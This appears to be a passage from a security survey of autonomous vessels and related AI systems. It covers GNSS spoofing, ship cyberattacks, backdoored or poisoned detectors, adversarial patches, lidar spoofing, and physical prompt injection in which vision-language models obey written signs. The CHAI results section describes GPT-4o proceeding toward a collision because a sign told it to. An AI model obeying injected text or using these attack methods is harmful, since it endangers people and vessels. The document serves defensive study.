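Governments have been more direct about the source of interference in northern Europe. Pole Star Global's *14 European States Warn of Russian GPS Interference Threatening Baltic Shipping* reports that fourteen coastal states wrote to the maritime community on 26 January 2026, saying that interference from Russia was making shipping less safe, particularly in the Baltic, and that others were falsifying AIS data. GPS World's *New GNSS interference report released* reports that a sensor the company GPSPatron put on a research ship picked up more complex interference than its earlier coastal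 station had. A news summary, *New Baltic study finds spoofing surge near Kaliningrad*, describes forged GPS signals combined with jamming of the Russian, European and Chinese systems. The jamming stops a receiver from checking the forged GPS signals against the other three systems.

GNSS interference affects more than the position on the chart. The Royal Institute of Navigation, a British professional body, surveyed people in the industry, and 212 of 271 respondents had experienced interference. Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* reports that 75% had seen AIS affected and 51% radar. Crews who have had trouble are more likely to answer such a survey, so these shares may be too high for shipping as a whole, but they show that AIS, radar and GNSS can fail together. In an announcement reproduced in RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in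 Maritime* (2026), the institute attributes this to radar and several other systems using GNSS data that their main function does not require.

### Groundings and collisions

The evidence that interference has caused accidents is much weaker than the evidence that it happens. The Royal Institute of Navigation says only that the media linked at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 to interference. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GNSS, says interference has already caused or been a big factor in groundings, collisions and fires.

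On 10 May 2025, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* cites abnormal positions in the ship's tracking data before the grounding. According to gCaptain, UKMTO had received reports of interference in the Red Sea the day before. Spoofing is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but tracking data cannot show what the officers saw or which instruments they were using.

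The tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the United Arab Emirates on 17 June 2025. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* documents sustained interference with Front Eagle's position before the collision. Lloyd's List reported that the ship's owner, Frontline, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the regional conflict and promised a full investigation. Frontline has an interest in the outcome, as does Windward, which sells tracking software.

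The bulk carrier Meghna Princess struck a rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga in December 2024, and Bangladeshi press reports blamed GPS jamming, citing an association of ships' officers. The ship's AIS track also shows it moving onto land, according to The Maritime Executive's *Union* (2025). Britain and twelve other states later told the IMO that interference had contributed to the grounding of a cargo ship called Princess, apparently the same vessel, according to the news aggregator AllMind AI. Those governments are in a dispute with Russia, and their statement is weaker evidence than an accident investigation would be.

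The bulk carrier Meshka ran onto a charted shoal between Denmark and Sweden on 31 May 2025, at about 12 knots and in good visibility. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MESHKA* (2026) found that the crew had planned the voyage badly and lacked detailed charts of the area. It does not list interference among the causes. The planned route crossed the shoal, so even a perfectly accurate position would not have prevented the grounding. Investigations matter because a grounding like this might look like spoofing on a tracking map.

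All of these ships had crews. An uncrewed vessel uses the same satellite signals and AIS protocol, so the interference would affect it in the same way. The Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC) advises crews in affected waters not to rely entirely on electronic navigation or the autopilot, and to confirm their position by traditional means. An uncrewed vessel has no one on board to do this, and an operator ashore may be looking at a chart that shows the same false position. In the institute's survey, crews also had to adjust or restart their GNSS receivers in 20% of cases before the receivers recovered fully. An uncrewed vessel would have to do this automatically or by remote command.

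The records provide less evidence about whether an attacker could steer a particular vessel to a particular place. Much of the interference is meant to protect ports and military sites from drones, and it affects merchant ships incidentally. The errors are also often easy to detect. gCaptain cites an average jump of 6,300 kilometres in early 2025, which a simple speed check would reject. But a naval USV may be one of the drones that the interference is meant to stop, which would give an enemy a reason to use subtler interference.

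### Navigating without satellites

A vessel can estimate its position without outside signals by measuring its own acceleration and rotation. Nobody can spoof these measurements by radio, but small errors accumulate. A constant error *a* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of about *½·a·t²* over short periods. If *a* is 0.001 metres per second squared, roughly a ten-thousandth of gravity, the error reaches 180 metres after ten minutes. The vessel therefore needs another way to correct its estimate regularly.

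Near land, radar can provide the correction. MarineLink's *Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD* (October 2026) reported a trial on a Kraken K3 Scout, an autonomous surface vessel, in the Solent off southern England. Voyant, a company that grew out of the University of Liverpool, used an algorithm called a particle filter to match live radar returns to stored maps.

A particle filter starts with many guesses about where the vessel is. It moves every guess according to the vessel's speed and heading, with some random variation, and compares what the radar should show from each place with what it does show. Each guess *xᵢ* receives a weight

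*wᵢ ∝ Pr(z | xᵢ, map),*

where *z* is the radar picture. If the radar shows a sea wall 800 metres to the north, a guess that puts the wall 500 metres away gets a low weight. The filter discards unlikely guesses, makes copies of likely ones and repeats the process, so the guesses gather around the true position.

A picture from the physical trial compares the filter's estimate with the GNSS position. MarineLink gives no accuracy figure and does not mention any attempt to jam or deceive the radar. The trial shows that the method can run on a small vessel at sea, but not that it can resist attack.

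The method is safe from false satellite signals only if no part of it, including the starting position and heading, depends on them. It also needs a coastline or other fixed features within radar range, so it cannot help in the open ocean. Jamming or false echoes could spoil the match, but an attacker would have to imitate a whole stretch of coast to move the position convincingly, which is much harder than adding one ship. Someone who altered the stored map could shift the position without sending any signal, and Wright lists false chart data among the known threats to ships. A naval vessel that switches off its radar to stay hidden cannot use the method.

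Low-orbit communications satellites are another option. A satellite 1,000 kilometres up is about twenty times closer than a GPS satellite, so a signal of the same power arrives some 400 times stronger. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, reports that new products use such signals to reduce the risk of jamming. A stronger signal is harder to jam, but the receiver still needs a way to tell a real signal from a forged one.

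Comparing sensors can expose some of these deceptions. Walter and colleagues tested this against false AIS and radar contacts in their 2025 study. A vessel can also fix its position by recognising landmarks with its cameras, as officers do by eye. This method uses no radio signals, but it relies on image recognition, which an attacker can fool with a poisoned dataset or a printed patch.

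## Break-ins through software, networks and shore control

An attacker who breaks into a vessel's computers can directly change the camera images, the model or the steering commands, without having to jam or spoof the sensors from outside. These break-ins often exploit the same kinds of flaws that let criminals into office networks.

### Weak points between the developer and the boat

Before attacking the Bauza's model, Walter and colleagues talked to staff, read internal documents and listed the software the developers used. They then searched the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue that NIST maintains, for known flaws in that software.

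The developers built the system from open-source libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. A flaw in one library can affect every project that uses it. Attackers also publish malicious packages that imitate real ones so that developers will install them by mistake. The team found several flaws, including one in a tool for reading settings files that could let an attacker run code, and one in a code-storage platform that could give outside users extra rights. Walter and colleagues say that updates would fix most of the flaws, and that most would not affect the model once it was on the boat. The main danger is during development, when an intruder on a developer's computer can change the software that the boat will later run.

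A developer who opens a ready-trained detector downloaded from a stranger may run malicious code hidden in the file. A model consists mostly of numbers, but files in the common pickle format can also contain instructions that the computer carries out when it opens them. Safetensors, an alternative format, avoids this by storing only data. Developers can also scan pickle files for known malicious code, or open untrusted files in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful program can do little damage. None of these precautions would reveal a backdoor in the model's parameters, because such a backdoor consists of numbers rather than code.

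The Bauza's detector came from Ultralytics, a supplier that Walter and colleagues say many governments and international organisations consider reputable. They still think an attacker could tamper with such a model before developers download it, and they expect model sharing through public hubs to create more opportunities for this.

The developers trained the model on a cloud service that several people could use from anywhere. Anyone who stole a password could poison the training images or replace the finished model without going near the boat. The team therefore recommended multi-factor authentication, limits on access and a log of who had used the account.

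The Bauza's computers share an onboard network, and an intruder on it could alter images before they reach the detector. The operator's commands travel over Starlink, and the boat can also be controlled by short-range radio for docking. Someone who took over the remote operations centre could steer the boat with the operator's own controls, and the boat would have no obvious way to distinguish the intruder's commands from the operator's.

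Walter and colleagues did not carry out a full conventional security test, so their list is a starting point. They found that the station's software records left out the dropout protection module, an omission that would make later flaws harder to track and fix. They also found no policy or risk assessment for attacks on AI.

### The tankers boarded in August 2026

On 21 August 2026, Coast Guard and FBI specialists boarded a tanker bound for the United States. The Coast Guard said "foreign cyber actors" had compromised the tanker's network (Greig, 2026, *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by ‘foreign cyber actors’*). News reports identified the ship as the VL Prosperity, a 333-metre supertanker carrying crude oil from Egypt to Texas.

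The FBI said a joint team had also boarded a second ship on 24 August. The Coast Guard mentioned only the first boarding, and neither agency explained the difference, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026). *The VL Prosperity Breach* (Martin, 2026) names the second ship as the Kohaku, a liquefied petroleum gas carrier. Bloomberg's *US Coast Guard and FBI Conduct Cyberattack Probes on Tankers* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, calls it a liquefied natural gas (LNG) carrier.

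The larger disagreement is about what the intruders did. In September the Coast Guard said there were currently "no reports of operational disruptions", danger to crews or harm to the environment. Iran's Mehr news agency, citing an unnamed crew member, had already reported that an attack in the Strait of Gibraltar had cut the VL Prosperity's communications for 30 hours, and that hackers had reduced the engine's cooling, increased its speed and disabled the fuel and engine-oil tank.

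US officials later supported part of this account. Bloomberg's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026), published on 5 October, cites unnamed officials who said investigators had found evidence that hackers temporarily accessed the propulsion system. They did not know how long the access had lasted or what the hackers could have controlled. The FBI repeated that there were no reports of disruption.

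Both statements can be true, since an intruder can reach a control system without changing anything. Bloomberg also reports that the ship lost communications before the boarding, which is harder to reconcile with the official statement. The word "currently" may mean that the agencies were describing only the ship's condition when they spoke.

The accounts also differ on time and place. Mehr dates the attack to 7 August near Gibraltar, while Bloomberg reports that the attackers accessed the propulsion system near the Texas coast. Martin wrote on 9 October that only Iranian state media had claimed direct access to propulsion, although Bloomberg had reported such access four days earlier. *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*, a blog post, quotes the US civilian cybersecurity agency saying that the attackers "did not appear to have taken control" of the vessels.

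More cases followed, though not all are confirmed attacks. In early September the crew of the Vivit Africa LNG suddenly lost access to some of the ship's control systems, according to Bloomberg's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026). The crew suspected an attack, but the Italian Coast Guard said the cause could not be identified.

By late November, US officials believed that hackers had compromised up to 50 commercial ships. According to NPR's *The U.S. government is investigating Iranian ties to as many as 50* (2026), the intruders used known flaws in Fortinet FortiGate devices, which manage firewalls and private network connections. They then moved from the ships' office computers to the operational technology, the computers that control machinery. An official told NPR that the intruders "could have impacted" propulsion, steering, navigation and cargo systems,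 but gave no example of this happening. The official also said the attacks were not sophisticated and that basic precautions could have prevented them.

Nobody has publicly established who was responsible. *U.S. Probes Suspected Iranian Cyberattacks on Up to 50 Ships, WSJ Reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report, which Reuters could not immediately verify, that Iran was a primary suspect and Russia a possible one. A Trump administration official said the US had found no evidence of Iranian involvement, according to *Iran Suspected in Cyberattacks on as Many as 50 Oil and Chemical* (Faisal, 2026). *US Coast Guard investigates wave of cyberattacks and bomb threats* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports the administration's position that Iran's guilt was unproven.

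These accounts include no attack on an AI system. The tankers had crews, and the intruders got in through ordinary network equipment. These recorded break-ins show that hackers can get close to a ship's machinery without deceiving a model.

### Whether an intruder would still deceive the model

An intruder who controls a ship's engine and rudder has no need to fool its detector, and even one who can reach only the detector has simpler options than an adversarial pattern, such as showing it old footage of an empty sea or raising the confidence threshold so that no detection counts. The best choice depends on which system the intruder can reach:

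| Where the intruder is | Simplest way to cause harm | When deceiving the model helps |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's computer or cloud account | Alter the software or the model before delivery | When the harm has to pass ordinary tests and appear only later |
| Camera feed | Replace the picture | When a check would notice missing or repeated footage |
| Flight computer or propulsion | Change the course or speed | When the failure has to look like an accident |
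| Remote operations centre | Send false commands | When the harm has to happen after the link fails |

The last row matters for the Bauza. An intruder who arrives through the satellite link loses access when the link fails, which is when the detector takes control. To cause a collision then, the intruder must have left something on board beforehand. This could be a hidden program, which security software and investigators look for, or a backdoored model, which looks like the legitimate one.

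A backdoor could also survive the clean-up after a break-in. Investigators spent four days aboard the VL Prosperity, according to Martin. On an autonomous vessel, a team might erase the computers and reinstall everything from the developer's copy. If the intruder had poisoned the model before the developer saved that copy, the team would reinstall the backdoor too. Checking the file's hash would not reveal the backdoor, because the developer's recorded hash would also come from the poisoned file.

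Staying hidden is worth most to an attacker who wants to use the access repeatedly. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a success is worth *V*, and each attempt exposes the intruder with probability *q*. On average, the intruder gets 1/*q* attempts, including the one that leads to exposure, so the expected total gain is

*p × V / q.*

In a made-up example, direct control succeeds 90% of the time and exposes the intruder 90% of the time, while deceiving the model succeeds 30% of the time and exposes the intruder 5% of the time. The total is *V* for direct control and 6*V* for deception, so a less reliable method can be better for the intruder.

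Deception largely loses this advantage if the aim is a collision, because investigators will look into a collision whatever caused it. Deception suits smaller harms that an attacker can repeat. A patrol boat might fail to report one kind of smuggling vessel for months, or false contacts might stop a boat like the Bauza each time its link failed. An operator could easily blame either problem on a mediocre detector. An attacker who wants one collision and doesn't mind being discovered would usually do better to take control of the vessel.

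### When AI finds the software flaws

AI models that search code for flaws make break-ins easier, but they also help the people who fix the code. A flaw stays useful to an attacker until defenders find it, the software's maker writes a fix and the operator installs it. AI speeds up the search most directly. It can also help write the fix, but the operator still has to install it on the ship.

The tanker intruders exploited flaws in FortiGate devices that were already known, which shows why installing patches matters. In September the Coast Guard and FBI warned that attackers "routinely scan for specific, unpatched vulnerabilities", according to NPR. If a ship has not installed last year's patches, finding new flaws faster only adds to the backlog.

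Suppose people find 100 flaws a month in the software a fleet uses, and the makers and operators fix 100. If AI doubles the number found while the number fixed stays the same, the list of unfixed flaws will grow by 1,200 in a year. The longer list does not mean the software has become worse, because some of those flaws would have existed anyway, unknown to the defenders. The danger grows if attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools.

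The number of flaws alone is also a poor measure of the danger to a vessel, since some are in features the developers do not use, as Walter and colleagues found with the Bauza. An attacker needs only one flaw in a part of the system they can reach. AI may help most with specialised marine equipment, which fewer security researchers have examined than common office software.

Software on an autonomous vessel can be slow to update for good reasons. A new version of a library might change how the detector processes images, so the developers should retest the detector before the boat sails. They also need to know what software is on board, which is harder when, as at Plymouth, the records leave out the module that steers the boat in an emergency.

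Easier break-ins strengthen the sceptics' argument that attackers will choose the simple route, but some attacks on models become easier too. An attacker who wanted to repeat the Plymouth team's backdoor could use an AI tool to find a way into the developers' computers, and would then only have to design the poison.

### How sailors would respond to a cyberattack

The people on board are the last defence against an intruder, but they may not realise that someone has broken in. For *Batten the Hatches* (2026), Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology interviewed 20 people who had worked on US military ships, most of them with the Coast Guard. The researchers described three emergencies: false GPS positions in clear weather, a loss of propulsion control in heavy traffic, and a failure of electronic navigation in a busy channel at night.

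Sixteen of the 20 answered the questions about these emergencies. All but one would start with steps to keep the ship safe, such as slowing down or heading for open water. Ten would prepare the anchor in case they lost control completely, and nine would warn nearby ships. Twelve would switch to backup equipment. If the electronic navigation failed, five would rely on "seaman's eye", which means steering by experience and what they could see.

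They would look for the cause only after that. Fifteen would check for physical damage and ten would restart the system. One officer said, "I'd assume it was anything but cyber at first." Von Brock and colleagues call this pattern "respond and then recognize". It works well against fires and flooding, and it limits the harm from a cyberattack even if the crew misjudges the cause. But an intruder may keep access while engineers look for a broken part.

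The pattern also depends on someone noticing a problem. Eighteen of the 20 said they would recognise an attack by obvious failures, while only six emphasised cross-checking instruments. A false position close to the true one might cause no obvious failure. In *Understanding Cybersecurity on a Ship* (gHale, 2026), Raymaker said that by the time a mariner realised something was wrong, a large ship might no longer be able to avoid a grounding or collision.

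Their training had done little to prepare them. Seventeen had taken the same annual online course, and 13 of the 20 considered it largely irrelevant to their work on board. Eighteen said their training did not distinguish office computers from the systems that run the ship, although the tanker intruders moved from one to the other.

These answers concern imagined emergencies, and people may act differently in real ones. The researchers recruited half of the participants through their own professional contacts, and nobody could discuss classified procedures. However, in an earlier interview study, *A Sea of Cyber Threats* (2025), ten mariners described their own encounters with cyber incidents.

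### What is lost without a crew

An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to smell smoke, look out of a window or check whether the engine is doing what the screen shows. NPR reported that crew on some of the hacked ships became suspicious when their email stopped working or they could not log in. An operator ashore might notice similar trouble with the link, but would see the vessel only through data that an intruder could alter.

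Backups are also harder to provide on an uncrewed vessel. An expert at the ship advisory firm DNV told Bloomberg that most vessels have other systems that let their crews keep operating after an attack. A crew can often start those systems by hand. Without a crew, the builder has to install the backups in advance and give the software or the remote operator a way to switch to them that the intruder cannot block. Walter and colleagues found that the Bauza lacked backup sensors, so it had little to switch to.

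Disconnecting a remotely operated boat is also harder than disconnecting a crewed ship. Von Brock and colleagues recommend teaching crews a few simple first steps, such as isolating an affected system where possible. A tanker's crew can cut off the internet and sail on. Cutting a remotely operated boat's satellite link to keep an intruder out also shuts out its operator. The boat then has to depend on its own software, which the intruder may already have changed.

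Removing the crew has some advantages. Nobody on board can be hurt, and software can compare every instrument several times a second to detect an attack, a method few of the sailors mentioned. This protection works only if the intruder cannot also alter the comparison program, so the program should run on a separate computer with its own sensors.

A builder could also copy the sailors' habit of treating suspect equipment as broken. The Bauza does nearly the opposite when its link fails, relying on the detector even if someone has tampered with it. The developers could make the boat stop at any sign of an intrusion, but then an attacker who only wanted to stop it could leave such a sign.

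## The same attacks on cars, drones and military target recognition

Few researchers have tested attacks on physical vessels. Cars and drones are easier to obtain, and experiments on them give a better idea of how well laboratory results carry over to real machines.

### Road signs and cars on sale

Most research on altered road signs has used detectors that academics trained or downloaded themselves. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used printed stickers or posters to hide signs from detectors or make false signs appear. Only two of the six included a commercial car, and each tested a single model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving conditions.

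Wang and colleagues tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, but agreed with the manufacturers not to say which four of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson). They reproduced three published attacks that had worked on unfamiliar detectors, designing each on two substitute models. They printed the attacks as stickers, put them on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and drove the cars past at 5 mph in bright sun on the roof of a car park. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised only one, which made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model.

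In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One attack failed against all four cars, although in its original paper it had worked 89.8% of the time and had also fooled an unnamed commercial car.

The two successful combinations worked in every run, and both hid stop signs from the same car. One of them used an attack that had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. An attack with a low average transfer rate can therefore still expose a serious weakness in one product.

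Wang and colleagues suspect that many attacks failed because the cars keep detected signs in memory. They displayed a sign to each car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A car with this kind of memory needs to detect a sign only once, so a patch has to work throughout the approach.

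Suppose an approach contains *m* moments long enough for the car to store a detection, and the patch hides the sign at moment *i* with probability *fᵢ*. The chance of hiding it throughout is

*f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ.*

An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs only one success. If *fᵢ* now stands for the chance of that at each moment, the overall chance is

*1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).*

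If an attack has a 0.5 probability of working at each of five moments, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and a false sign about 97%. Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to the three hiding attacks, using detectors that the attacker knew fully. The average success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1%, and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

Memory likely explains the attacks' failures on real cars, but the tests do not prove it, because the car that was fooled has this memory and the one car without it resisted every attack. The formulas also treat each moment as independent. A patch that works at one moment will often work at the next, so the true chance of hiding a sign may be higher than the formulas give.

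The Bauza's loiter mode has much the same effect as the cars' memory, because one detection is enough to stop the boat. Success rates measured on single pictures of ships therefore probably overstate how easily an attacker could hide a ship from the Bauza and understate how easily a false contact could stop the boat.

### False and missing objects in laser scans

Many self-driving cars also carry lidar, a scanner that measures distances by timing laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can shine a laser at the scanner to add points where there is no object or suppress the points from a real one. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that the number of false points rose from 140 in an early study to 4,200 and then 16,000 in later ones. It notes that researchers still mostly test these attacks on early detectors that examine one scan at a time, so the published success rates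 may not apply to newer designs.

Earlier physical tests of LiDAR spoofing used stationary or very slow vehicles, with the attacker at most 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a device that tracks a moving scanner and keeps a laser aimed at it. They tested it on a private road against a car travelling at up to 60 km/h, starting from about 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the attack hid a pedestrian beside the lane from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the pedestrian. The car needs those 20 metres to brake at that speed, not counting reaction time.

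The results were less clear for a newer scanner that marks its own pulses so it can reject others. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. The detector missed the pedestrian about 51% of the time at that shorter distance even without an attack, so the attack made no visible difference there.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a research vehicle driven by the open-source software Autoware. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. In another run, it was travelling at 15 km/h when it stopped for a wall that did not exist, and it remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted. These tests showed how sensor errors affected the vehicle's driving, which few studies do. However, the vehicle used an older scanner and detected obstacles by laser alone.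 Sato and colleagues acknowledge that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

An attacker can also use mirrors, without any electronics, to make a laser scanner detect phantom vehicles. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software that removed 96.31% of the false points in nine recordings and kept 99.99% of the others.

A false object does not always cause a dangerous manoeuvre, because a car brakes hard only for something close or on course to hit it, as Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks. Making a false object appear within five metres of a modern scanner remains difficult, but a false vehicle farther away could cause hard braking if it appeared to move and the car's software predicted a collision.

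### Driving systems that combine sensors

A car with both a camera and a laser scanner can use one to check the other, a technique called sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against fusion. The success rates of the other 55 attacks may not apply to a car that combines its sensors.

The protection fusion gives depends on how the software combines the sensors' results. Suppose an attack hides an object from the camera half the time and, independently, from the scanner a fifth of the time. If the software reports an object when either sensor detects it, the object stays hidden 10% of the time. If both sensors have to agree, it stays hidden 60% of the time. Requiring agreement works better against false objects, because the attacker then has to deceive both sensors. Many systems instead use a trained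 model to combine the data, which makes their behaviour harder to predict.

Several attacks have beaten sensor fusion. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) used a 3D-printed object to deceive the camera and laser scanner at once in open-source driving software. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), that object evaded every fusion detector in the study. The survey also describes a 2022 attack on laser data alone that defeated all eight algorithms its designers tried, some of which also used a camera, and a 2024 attack that used one object against camera, laser and radar together. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) attacked fusion models through the camera alone, because a printed patch is cheaper than equipment for deceiving a laser scanner.

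Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tried to make a camera and a laser scanner agree on an object that was not there. They added matching false cars and pedestrians to 400 stored scenes, and the software reported 85.5% of them as real. This is limited evidence against sensor fusion because the detector, PointPillars, normally uses laser data alone, and the main results include no comparison with false laser points that lack a matching image. The false objects also came from recordings of real cars and pedestrians, which a working detector should recognise. The test was digital, and in practice an attacker would have to deceive both sensors within about a tenth of a second of each other while the car was moving.

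### Written words that act as commands

Some experimental robots use vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, such as an instruction to stop or turn. An attacker can exploit these models' ability to read signs by placing a written command in the scene. Unlike an adversarial patch, the command is legible to people and works through its meaning.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested such commands on two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the openly available InternVL. The attacker used a language model to suggest short phrases, then ran a search for the phrase and colours that worked best across many pictures. The attacker could not see inside the target model but could query it and knew its task instructions.

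The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The figures in brackets are the rates without a sign. The digital results come from images that were not used to design the signs.

| Task | Kind of test | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing | Digital, simulated scenes | 71.4% (0%) | 52.2% (21.9%) |
| Drone looks for a particular police car | Digital, simulated scenes | 91.0% (0%) | 66.5% (15.0%) |
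| Car chooses its next action | Digital, street photographs | 81.9% (2.1%) | 51.3% (33.1%) |
| Small robotic car, sign on the vehicle ahead | Physical | 87.8% (4.3%) | 54.3% (17.4%) |
| Small robotic car, sign beside its path | Physical | 92.5% (4.3%) | 42.1% (17.4%) |

The rates without a sign matter most for InternVL, because it often gave the wrong answer in the driving task even without one. The sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points. In the physical tests, the researchers printed the signs, photographed them with the robot's camera in different positions and light, and scored the model's answers to the photographs. They compared these answers with those for scenes that had no sign, so the results do not show how much a harmless sign would have changed the answers.

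In one physical test, GPT-4o's explanation identified the vehicle ahead and mentioned a possible collision, but the model still proceeded because the sign instructed it to. The wording of a sign usually mattered more than its appearance, though colour could make a large difference. In the landing task, black and white signs succeeded against GPT-4o 25.5% of the time, compared with 72.8% for signs with optimised colours. Commands in Chinese and Spanish also worked, which could make a sign less obvious to bystanders.

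Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a continuous flight in a simulator. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof. When the other roof had a sign describing it as safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. The success rate of a sign designed for a single view fell from 84.4% on that view to 48.4% on new scenes.

Later work suggests the problem extends beyond these two models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) considers commands placed in physical scenes. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) describes text that delays a robot by making its model reason longer. A delay of a few seconds would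 usually be more dangerous for a car than for a slow boat in open water.

A safe driving model has to work out which signs apply to it, so telling it to ignore all text would not solve the problem. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a driving model on edited street photographs. The model followed an advertisement's instruction to turn right, and it also drove past a genuine "Road Closed" sign.

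There seems to be no published test of written commands on a vessel. The Bauza's detector could not follow one, because it outputs only bounding boxes, classes and scores. The attack would matter if a builder added a vision-language model to interpret the scene or plan the route. Such a model might need to read ships' names and harbour notices, so it might also read a command that a hostile crew had painted on a hull.

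### Disguise in the war in Ukraine

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed tyres on top of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base. DroneXL (2024) reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95MS bombers at Olenya, in the Arctic.

The clearest official comment came in September 2024 from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, but in the quoted remark Moore described only an effect on software and gave no evidence of Russian intentions. According to the news site Aussiedlerbote, an unnamed NATO official had earlier told CNN that the tyres were probably a defence against drones.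 The site added that their effect was uncertain.

The evidence about warships is weaker. Russia's Black Sea Fleet painted large parts of some ships black around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that compares an infrared image of its target with stored ones. In *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, The War Zone inferred that the paint was very likely meant to break up the ships' outlines and prevent a match. It also inferred that silhouettes of bombers painted on the ground at Engels-2, and of a submarine at a naval base, were probably decoys for the same kind of missile.

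None of these accounts measures how well the disguises worked. That would require comparing how often the same weapon hit covered and uncovered targets, and air defences, weather and the quality of the target information would all affect the result. The missiles may also use older image-matching methods that involve no trained model. The disguises are documented attempts at deception, probably aimed at recognition software, but they do not show that adversarial machine learning has worked in combat. Any success they had came without the calculated patterns found in research on patches.

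Moore's point was about how quickly armed forces can adapt. Soldiers who see tyres on aircraft could label new pictures and retrain the model to recognise the aircraft. If that takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. A navy with autonomous vessels would have the same difficulty.

### What changes at sea

Distance makes a printed pattern less useful. Wang and colleagues measured patches on stop signs from up to 30 metres away. An American stop sign is about 75 centimetres wide, so a pattern 500 metres away would have to be 12.5 metres wide to look as large to the same camera as the sign does at 30 metres. The largest sheet in the Plymouth backdoor trial, two metres wide, would look at least that large only within 80 metres. Written commands have the same limitation because a model must be able to read the letters.

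Vessels also approach each other slowly. A car at 30 mph covers 30 metres in just over two seconds, while a boat at 10 knots takes about 97 seconds to cover 500 metres. Suppose a patch has a 99% chance of hiding a ship in each second, independently of the others. Its chance of hiding the ship throughout would be 98% over two seconds but only 38% over 97 seconds. Over the same 97 seconds, a pattern with only a 1% chance per second of creating a false contact would have a 62% chance of stopping the Bauza at least once. The real figures would depend on how closely success in one second is linked to success in the next.

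Slow manoeuvres can also help the attacker. A large ship has to start turning or stopping far from an obstacle, so the attacker only needs to hide the obstacle until it is too late to avoid it. At that range, however, a patch may look too small to work, and falsifying the AIS or GNSS data might be more effective.

Open water has few landmarks for checking a suspicious reading. Zhang and colleagues found that consistency checks on cameras and laser scanners work best in surroundings with many features. They also note that cars, ground robots and drones can limit the effect of false GNSS signals by comparing them with inertial sensors, laser scans and camera images. Their review does not cover vessels, but a boat far from land would have little for a laser or camera to match, though it would still have inertial sensors. Sound at certain frequencies can disturb these sensors, and researchers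 have used it against drones, but the attacker has to be close and aim precisely. The attack would probably be less dangerous for a boat than for a drone, which needs the readings to stay in the air.

Waves would make some attacks harder. The laser device that Sato and colleagues built follows a car from side to side but not up and down, because they assumed a flat, straight road and a scanner at a known height. A boat rolls and pitches, so the device would have to track it in both directions.

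Researchers also have fewer pictures of ships, especially unusual ones, than of road traffic. The shore-camera study described earlier had only 261 pictures of uncrewed craft. A detector trained on so few examples may be easier to fool in unfamiliar light or weather, but an attacker with the same shortage will build a poorer substitute model. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Measuring this would require a test like the one on the four cars, with the same printed patterns shown to the detectors on vessels from several builders.

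## Attacks on medical AI, power grids and industrial plants

An adversarial patch on a ship has to work despite distance, glare and waves. Medical language models and power grid control software receive their input as text or numbers, so an attacker only has to deliver the right data. Digital tests of these attacks are therefore more realistic than digital tests on pictures of ships. The main difficulty is reaching the data, which may be on a public website, in a hospital's image archive or in a locked substation.

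### Poisoned medical language models

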